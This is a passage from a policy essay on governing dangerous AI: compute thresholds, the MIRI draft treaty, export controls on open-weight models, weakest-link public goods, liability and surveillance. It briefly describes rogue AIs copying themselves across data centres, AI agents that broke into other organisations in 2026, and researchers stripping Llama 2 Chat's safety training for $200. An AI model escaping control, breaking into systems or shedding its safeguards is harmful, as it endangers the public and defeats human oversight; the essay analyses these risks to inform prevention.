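Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency that could lower the limit in this way to compensate for better algorithms. That would work for the first few years, when the rule would still affect only companies. But a threshold of 10^22 FLOP would cover anyone with about $15,000 to spend on rented chips, including students and hobbyists. Sastry and colleagues want to exempt small-scale computing, partly to protect privacy. As algorithms improve, though, small-scale computing will eventually be enough to produce the dangerous capability, and a rule could then catch it only through surveillance of ordinary people.

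One of proponents' two answers is that a fixed threshold keeps covering the most capable models, because the performance effect keeps the biggest spenders ahead. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing them addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time". This answer is good for hacking, where defenders benefit from having the better model, but much weaker for pathogens.

The other answer is that controlling compute gives time to build defences. Pilz and colleagues argue that the success of measures against harm depends on how long a capability takes to spread from the large developer that discovers it to malicious or irresponsible people. Nobody knows how long that would be. Suppose better DNA screening and faster vaccines took three years to put in place. A rule that kept small actors out until the required compute had fallen to 10^24 FLOP would provide enough time if the requirement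 fell by a factor of 3 each year, but not if it fell by a factor of 10.

One of the two weaknesses Bengio sees in chip controls is that the cost of training could collapse, which he considers possible but far from certain. He recommends "defense in depth", with chip controls as one layer among several. A sudden fall in cost would be worse than a gradual one, because regulators who knew a fall was coming could lower a threshold on a schedule. The transformer alone cut the operations needed for training by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

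### Spreading out the training, or computing more later

Companies usually train a model in one place because the chips have to exchange data constantly. If researchers found a way for chips to communicate much less, a developer could divide a training run among many small data centres, which would make the run harder to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that an international agreement might have to prohibit research on such methods.

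Distributed training makes a run easier to hide but not necessarily cheaper, since the developer still needs about as many chips in total. It would therefore help a small terrorist group less than a government that wanted to cheat on a treaty.

A threshold on training compute doesn't count the operations that a reasoning model uses before it answers, so a model below the threshold might do as well as a larger one above it if someone gives it enough compute at run time. But an actor with a published model and only a few chips can't supply that much. If a dangerous capability needed a great deal of compute every time someone used it, controls on chips would still provide some protection after the weights were public. That protection might not last, because developers could distil the model into one that needs less compute.

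### The MIRI draft agreement

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed plan to deal with all these problems at once. It includes the text of a treaty that the United States and China would lead. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

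The MIRI draft prohibits new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are unrestricted. The upper limit is below the compute used to train some models that people can already download. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. The draft would prohibit training either model today, though people could keep using existing copies.

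Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 of these chips would take about five years to reach the 10^24 limit but only 18 days to reach 10^22. An unmonitored cluster could break the rule on approval quite easily, but would have great trouble breaking the ban. At 3x a year, algorithms would become ten times more efficient in about two years, and the same cluster could then match today's 10^24 model in six months.

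The draft also restricts research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this is controversial and normally a bad idea, but argue that better algorithms would otherwise keep improving AI until ordinary home computers became dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the prohibited research, so governments could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

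The agencies that enforce the treaty would also have to find the chips that already exist. Scher and colleagues insist on this because the danger depends on how many chips go unmonitored, however small their share of the total. Suppose the world had the equivalent of ten million H100s and inspectors found 99% of them. If one government had all the missing 100,000, it could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a month. A one-month run at the treaty's limit needs only 1,000 chips, so inspectors would have to find more than 99.99% to rule one out. Intelligence agencies could look for unusual power consumption and follow sales records, but finding that many chips would still be extremely difficult.

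A country could also withdraw openly and start training with the chips in its own data centres. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would leave little time to react, whereas dismantling the chips and the factories might delay such training by a decade or more. Their plan keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing AI. Violators would first face sanctions and, if those failed, stronger measures to disrupt their projects. This threat would be much less credible against a nuclear power than against a small state.

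The draft treaty would give governments more power to monitor researchers and data centres, which an authoritarian government could abuse. Scher and colleagues reply that the current path is worse, because an aligned superintelligence might put between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. But they also think developers are unlikely to solve alignment in time, so by their own account this is not the most likely outcome. Their stronger reply is that the current path risks extinction, and how convincing this is depends on how likely one thinks extinction would be without a treaty.

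The agreement's proponents believe it would be sufficient if countries adopted it now, but recognise that the political will doesn't exist. They also want it in place before anyone trains a dangerous model, because after that governments would have to control the use of AI as well as its training, which would be much more intrusive.

### What controls can do once the weights are public

Bengio also thinks unsecured model weights weaken chip controls, because fine-tuning takes so little compute. Sastry and colleagues give the example of researchers who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and a single graphics processor, so no rule about large data centres would have applied to them.

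The two weaknesses also differ in speed. Better algorithms increase the number of capable actors over several years, but publishing a model's weights can increase it within hours.

Khawam's Lawfare article *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that export controls can still work after developers have lost control of the weights, but only at the right chokepoints. The article opens with an attempt to control closed models, in which the Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June 2026 that it needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government had never before extended export controls to AI models and access to them, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department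 Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

The Commerce Department shut off Anthropic's models worldwide with a single letter. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, while Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions. The department could not have shut off Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released the same month as the letter, in this way because its weights were open.

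The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, goes further than Khawam and claims that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints. If so, the main chokepoint left after a model is published is the supply of chips, which limits who can run very many copies of the model or train a better one. Controls on the model files themselves would achieve little. Just Security points out that export controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, which would end open access, and would do little about domestic misuse. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 restricted exports of the weights of powerful closed models but exempted open-weight ones, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025.

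R Street's claim is too strong for the period before a model's weights are published, when they are still on the developer's servers and a government can forbid their release. Trivium China Podcast's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* describes reported talks in July between China's commerce ministry and Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting transfers of training data and model weights abroad. Such limits could be used to block the release of weights.

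American companies can also make it harder for others to distil their models by refusing access to suspected copiers. But the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* reports that OpenAI and Google have supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. That is legal under current export rules, which don't restrict a subsidiary's access to AI just because its parent company is on an American list of security concerns.

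## Rules that would have to bind every developer

An export rule that restricts a parent company but not its subsidiary is easy to get around, and most AI regulation has gaps of this sort. If one unsafe developer is enough for a catastrophe, any gap could be fatal, which suggests that safety rules must bind every developer in the world. Whether they must depends on how developers' individual precautions combine to protect everyone else, a kind of problem economists studied long before there were AI companies.

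### Sea walls and vaccines

A public good, such as clean air, benefits everyone once it exists, and one person can enjoy it without leaving less for others. People tend to supply too little of it because each hopes somebody else will pay. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies this to AI companies, which pay the full cost of their safety measures but get only part of the benefit.

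The usual analysis assumes that contributions simply add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, considered two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, everybody gets the smallest amount that anyone has contributed:

X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Under the best-shot rule, the largest single contribution determines what everybody gets. Laboratories searching for a vaccine roughly follow this rule, since one good vaccine may be enough. Farmers who each maintain a stretch of the sea wall around a low island face the weakest-link rule, because the water comes in wherever the wall is lowest.

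Hirshleifer found that the shortage of a public good is milder under the weakest-link rule than when contributions add up, and worst under the best-shot rule. A farmer who neglects his own stretch of wall floods his own fields, however high his neighbours have built, so he can't free-ride on them. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports experiments that strongly confirmed these predictions.

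If AI safety worked like the sea wall, developers would have a good reason to be careful even without a law, but that result assumes every farmer wants to stay dry. Someone in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual wants a catastrophe, and an overconfident developer thinks there is no danger. If one farmer builds nothing, the whole island is unprotected, and the others gain nothing by maintaining their stretches.

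The economist Scott Barrett applied these ideas to countries in his book *Why Cooperate?* Anomaly (2009) explains in *Book Review* that eradicating polio is a weakest-link good because it takes every country, and a failed state can spoil the effort for all the rest. Rich countries therefore have a selfish reason to help poor ones. The eradication of smallpox shows that this can work, but the campaign nearly failed. Some countries could not have eliminated the disease without help, and the money was hard to find even though the benefits exceeded the costs by more than 400 to one.

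Smallpox was an easier problem in one important respect, because the weak links were mostly governments that lacked the capacity to do their part, and other countries could provide it. Money and training could also help a careless AI developer, but they would only make a malicious one more dangerous.

### How much the worst developer matters

For AI safety to fit the weakest-link rule exactly, a single rogue AI must be certain to get past the defences. If the defences sometimes work, the worst developer still matters most but does not determine the outcome alone.

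Suppose 99 careful developers each have a 0.1% chance per year of producing a rogue AI, and one careless developer has a 50% chance. The table gives the yearly risk of catastrophe.

| | No defences | Defences stop nine rogue AIs in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes | 55% | 5.9% |
| The 99 become perfectly safe | 50% | 5.0% |
| The careless developer becomes as careful as the rest | 9.5% | 1.0% |

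A law that binds only the 99 careful developers reduces the risk very little in either column, as expected from the single-actor argument. But defences alone reduce the risk to 5.9%, while reforming the careless developer without defences reduces it only to 9.5%. So even if one failure is enough, it doesn't strictly follow that safety must hold for every actor. Good defences with an incomplete law can be safer than a perfect law without defences, though combining good defences with a perfect law is much safer than either.

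Discovering how to build a safe AI and getting developers to build it that way are different kinds of public good. AI Impacts (2016), which used Barrett's categories, classed the technical problem as a "single best effort", like deflecting an asteroid, because one country could solve it for everyone. It classed not seizing the benefits of superintelligence for one's own country as "mutual restraint", like not using nuclear weapons. Its analysis assumed that governments would lead the development of AI, but the distinction applies equally to companies. One laboratory can discover a safe design, and public money can pay for the search. Adoption is a weakest-link problem, because the design doesn't reduce the danger from developers who ignore it.

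### What the law can do to each kind of actor

Careless companies are the easiest to influence, since most of them care about money. Suppose a precaution costs $100 million and lowers the chance of a $100 billion disaster by one percentage point, which makes it worth $1 billion to society. A company worth $1 trillion that must pay for any damage it causes will take the precaution. A start-up worth $5 billion can't lose more than $5 billion, so the precaution saves it only $50 million on average, and skipping the precaution makes financial sense.

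Economists call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages it owes. Small developers are the most likely to be in this position, so liability deters them least. They are also the ones who would gain the means to create a rogue AI if those means became widespread. Liability also works badly for the largest disasters, because nobody can collect damages after an extinction. Compulsory insurance would help somewhat, since an insurer has a financial interest in how its customers behave.

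Auditors look for danger before anyone has suffered harm, so audits avoid this problem. Several of the break-ins of 2026 began in badly configured tests, a kind of mistake that a competent outsider might notice. A law that binds every competitor also helps companies that want to be more careful but fear falling behind.

A developer who believes that AI should replace humanity is harder to deter, since a fine won't change that belief. But such a person needs a large supply of chips, investors who don't want to lose their money, and engineers who don't want to go to prison. Protecting whistleblowers may do more than punishing the founder, because somebody on the staff is likely to know which safeguards the company has left out.

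Penalties hardly matter to people who accept their own destruction. Bostrom points out that if a technology is destructive enough, deterrence fails even when the police are certain to catch every attacker. The law can still reach these people through their suppliers. A company that sells DNA, rents out chips or publishes weights wants to stay in business, so a duty to check customers or test models can influence it even when penalties don't deter the customer. This is a good answer to the complaint that criminals ignore the law, but it doesn't apply to someone who no longer needs a supplier because they already have the weights and a computer that can run them.

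Governments are the hardest actors to bind by law because they write the laws. The EU's AI Act, for example, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. Only other states can put pressure on a military that develops AI recklessly.

### Who the rules of 2026 cover

The EU's AI Act has the widest coverage of the main laws. Since August 2025, it has placed duties on companies anywhere that put general-purpose models on the European market, with extra duties for the most capable models. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue, or $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion.

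American state laws are narrower. California's frontier law, SB 53, applies to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and it places the heaviest duties on those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company with $20 billion in revenue. New York's RAISE Act closely follows SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 also applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

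The White House accord of September 2026 covers even fewer developers, since only Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Such a promise can raise standards among companies that care about their reputation, but it does nothing about a developer who didn't sign.

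There is a good case for rules aimed at large developers. Only a few companies can now train the most dangerous models, and the agents that broke into other organisations in 2026 belonged to some of the richest. A rule for every student with a graphics card would cost a great deal and prevent almost nothing. Blomquist and colleagues also warn that talk of shared responsibility must not excuse leading developers and states, since they have by far the most control over what happens.

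Even today, however, the revenue test is a poor measure of danger. A training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million on the assumptions used earlier, and a start-up can raise that much before it has sold anything. With no revenue, the start-up would escape California's heaviest duties. The compute tests leave out other developers. The efficient Chinese open-weight models of 2025, for example, fall below the European threshold for extra duties and far below the Californian one. European officials can apply the extra duties to a model under the threshold, but they have to notice it and decide it is dangerous enough.

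Most people who modify models are also exempt. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The researchers who undid Llama 2 Chat's safety training for $200 used far less than that.

If capabilities keep spreading, a small company could train its own version of a dangerous model within two to six years of the first one. Legislation can take about as long. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its duties for general-purpose models applied only from August 2025, more than four years later. If legislators wait to start drafting until small developers can train dangerous models, the law could easily take effect too late.

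One solution is to make the duties depend on what a model can do. In 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists that included Bengio met in Venice and proposed "early-warning thresholds" for dangerous capabilities, in a statement that Gardels prints in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing. Developers of models above the thresholds would have to submit a safety case, a documented argument that the system is very unlikely to cause harm, and governments could require independent experts to approve it before any further training or release.

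Such a law would cover small developers as soon as they became dangerous, without having to be amended. But it would be harder to enforce than a revenue test. Officials can find a company with $500 million in revenue by reading its accounts, whereas six people with rented chips may never tell anybody what they have built.

### Getting other countries to agree

No country can bind every developer by itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that countries don't need identical regulations, but that coordination works only if it covers the actors and activities that create the danger. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed treaties, notes that checking compliance will probably also take international cooperation because the supply chain for AI hardware is global.

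*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues from the precautionary principle that international law already requires states to address the threat from AI, because conclusive evidence might come too late. Even if this is right, a duty that nobody enforces won't change much, though it might help a government that wants to act and needs a reason.

Barrett's comparison of two environmental treaties suggests what enforcement would take. Once enough countries had signed the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, it imposed trade sanctions on those that stayed out or broke the rules. Staying out became very expensive after most countries had joined. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change set limits for only the 38 wealthiest countries, which left more than 150 others free to benefit from the cuts without making any. Anomaly adds that Montreal's task was also easier because the chemicals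 it restricted had cheap substitutes.

The Venice scientists borrowed part of the Montreal approach when they suggested that countries make access to their markets conditional on global safety standards. The countries that control the chip supply could do something similar with chips. Companies would lose little from a ban on dangerous general-purpose agents if safer systems could replace them. Bengio thinks that specialised AI systems, which have no broad understanding of people or the world, are much safer and could still do a great deal of good. But they can't yet do everything companies want from general-purpose agents, so AI looks harder to replace than the chemicals in old refrigerators, and more like coal in that respect.

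A treaty on rogue AI would also need better coverage than either of these. Monaco's emissions make no real difference to the climate, but one data centre in Monaco could be enough to create a rogue AI.

The United States and China are the obvious place to start, because their companies train nearly all the leading models and publish most of the leading open-weight ones. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which nearly match, except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI". Trump disliked the term "AI" and uses "Super Intelligence" to mean the same thing, so the talks are not necessarily about systems smarter than people.

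In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the countries, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

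The dialogue doesn't bind any developer, so it does very little to address premise 3. The incident channel might do more to address premise 4, because if a rogue AI is copying itself across data centres in both countries, each government needs to know quickly that the other is also under attack and isn't responsible.

Bengio sees hope for a real treaty because a rogue AI could endanger people of every nationality, which gives rival countries a shared interest in preventing one. Fear of nuclear war probably brought the United States and the Soviet Union to negotiate in much the same way. Bostrom draws a gloomier lesson from that history. Both sides accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, and getting rid of most of the weapons could also have saved more than ten trillion dollars, but decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Bostrom is more persuasive about how long agreement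 takes, but nuclear weapons gave each side a way to threaten the other, and an AI that nobody controls is useless for that. The hard part will be persuading governments that the systems they are racing to build could become uncontrollable.

### What it would take to stop every individual

Treaties bind governments, which then have to control the people inside their borders. Bostrom argues that protecting civilization from whatever people might invent would take both preventive policing that can stop any individual or small group and global governance that can make states cooperate even when their vital interests are at stake. Both are needed because a state that polices its own citizens perfectly is still exposed to what people do in states that don't.

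Bostrom imagines an extreme version of such policing, which he calls the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted video and audio to a computer. AI examines what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can talk to the wearer or send the police. He calculates that monitoring everyone in the world would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world GDP.

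False accusations would be a bigger problem than the expense. Suppose the system detects 99% of the 8,000 or so people in the apocalyptic residual, missing 80, and wrongly flags one innocent person in 10,000. It would then accuse 800,000 innocent people, about a hundred for every real plotter. Bostrom thinks the public might accept locking people up at that ratio after a few great cities had been destroyed.

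Monitors would probably make more mistakes with AI than with bombs. Bostrom writes that the feasibility of such policing depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether the police can distinguish them from behaviour they don't want to forbid. With AI, the preparations are hard to see and hard to distinguish from legitimate work. Someone who fine-tunes a model to kill people sits at a computer and types, just like someone who fine-tunes a model to sort invoices, so the monitors would have to read everything.

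Full coverage would also require every country to take part. Bostrom says that if one malicious use of a technology could kill billions, it would be unacceptable for even a single state to lack the necessary controls. An otherwise well-governed country that refused them because its constitution protects privacy would be comparable to a failed state that shelters terrorists. Many people will see this conclusion as a reason to doubt the premises.

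Bostrom does not recommend the Panopticon. He says he is not judging whether it would be good on balance, and he describes several of its dangers. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and make everyone cautious and conventional, and a world government that adopted a bad ideology might never allow anything better to replace it. But he also worries that a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond, while a surveillance system takes years to build, so he considers building one in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He calls the drawback "turnkey totalitarianism", because whoever comes to power later would only have to switch the system on.

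He suggests more modest steps first, such as tracking dangerous materials, vetting laboratory staff and making suppliers check their customers. These would restrict freedom far less, but they protect only against dangers somebody has already thought of, and perhaps only for a while.

### Why Bengio rejects a world dictatorship

Bengio cites Bostrom's paper for the idea of a world dictatorship with constant surveillance. This is a little unfair to Bostrom, who explored the idea without endorsing it. Bengio objects that such a government would destroy democracy and human rights and wouldn't prevent rogue AIs.

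Bengio's second objection is that an authoritarian government, besides putting its own power first, has nobody to correct its mistakes. He gives the example of rulers who wrongly believe they would be safe if their AI went wrong. In his essay on AI and democracy, he compares a dictator to a statistical method that settles on a single explanation of the data, and a democracy to one that weighs all the plausible explanations.

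This picture of democracies is too favourable, since the companies whose agents broke into other organisations in 2026 were all based in democracies. A dictatorship might also be quite good at stopping its citizens from building a rogue AI, but it would keep the most powerful AI for itself. Suppose the people who now have the means have a combined 10% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, and a world government takes the means from all of them. People are then safer only if the government's own chance of causing one is below 10% a year. A government that answers to nobody and needs AI to stay in power might not meet even that low standard.

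Bengio's alternative is the kind of oversight democracies already practise when they license weapons, monitor large movements of money and restrict human cloning, without watching everybody all the time. This would be enough for the large companies and probably for most of their suppliers, but not for one person with a downloaded model that could kill millions. Bengio's position therefore depends on keeping such models out of circulation.

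### One controller may be enough too

Milder restrictions than a dictatorship also concentrate power. Bengio acknowledges that licensing and limits on open-weight models could give dangerous amounts of power to the people who run the few permitted laboratories. The single-actor argument then applies to those people. Suppose that only five laboratories may build the most powerful AI, and that each has a 1% chance per year of falling under the control of someone reckless or malicious enough to cause a catastrophe with it. The chance that at least one of them does so within ten years is about 40%.

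This strong objection shows that a restriction is only as effective as the controls on whoever is exempt from it. It does not justify giving everybody access, since that would add many more people who could misuse the technology.

One safeguard is to require several parties to agree before anyone can use a dangerous system. Bengio wants a committee rather than one person to decide what to ask of a new and much more capable AI, and would ideally leave the most powerful systems to neutral international organisations. His later plan for a network of defensive laboratories also spreads control over several countries, in case one of them stops being a democracy. Bostrom proposes a surveillance system that would likewise need permission from several independent parties to operate, and would show each official only what the job requires.

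Sharing control can greatly reduce the chance of disaster. Suppose five people each have a 10% chance of approving a disastrous action. If any of them can act alone, the chance of disaster is 41%. If a majority must agree, it falls to 0.9%, and if all five must agree, to one in 100,000. But these figures assume that the five decide independently, and they may well share advisers and fear the same rival. Requiring everyone to agree also makes it harder to respond quickly to a rogue AI. And a vote gives no protection if one member physically controls the computers and can ignore the result.

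Bengio's proposal to let trusted researchers examine restricted systems is another safeguard. Independent researchers could find faults that the laboratory had missed or chosen not to disclose. They would be a good check on recklessness but a weaker one on a deliberate grab for power, because whoever runs the laboratory can lock them out. A sudden refusal of access would at least be a useful warning if somebody outside had the authority to act on it.

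Bengio's remaining reply is to restrict only systems that nobody has shown to be safe. Most AI would stay unrestricted. But there is no accepted way to prove that a very capable system is safe, so for now the rule would restrict all such systems. Somebody would also have to judge the proofs, and a judge captured by one group could approve that group's systems and reject its rivals'.

A proof of safety would have to cover the AI's owner as well as the AI. An AI that reliably does what its owner wants meets the standard for preventing accidents, but it is more dangerous than an unreliable one if its owner wants to rule the world.
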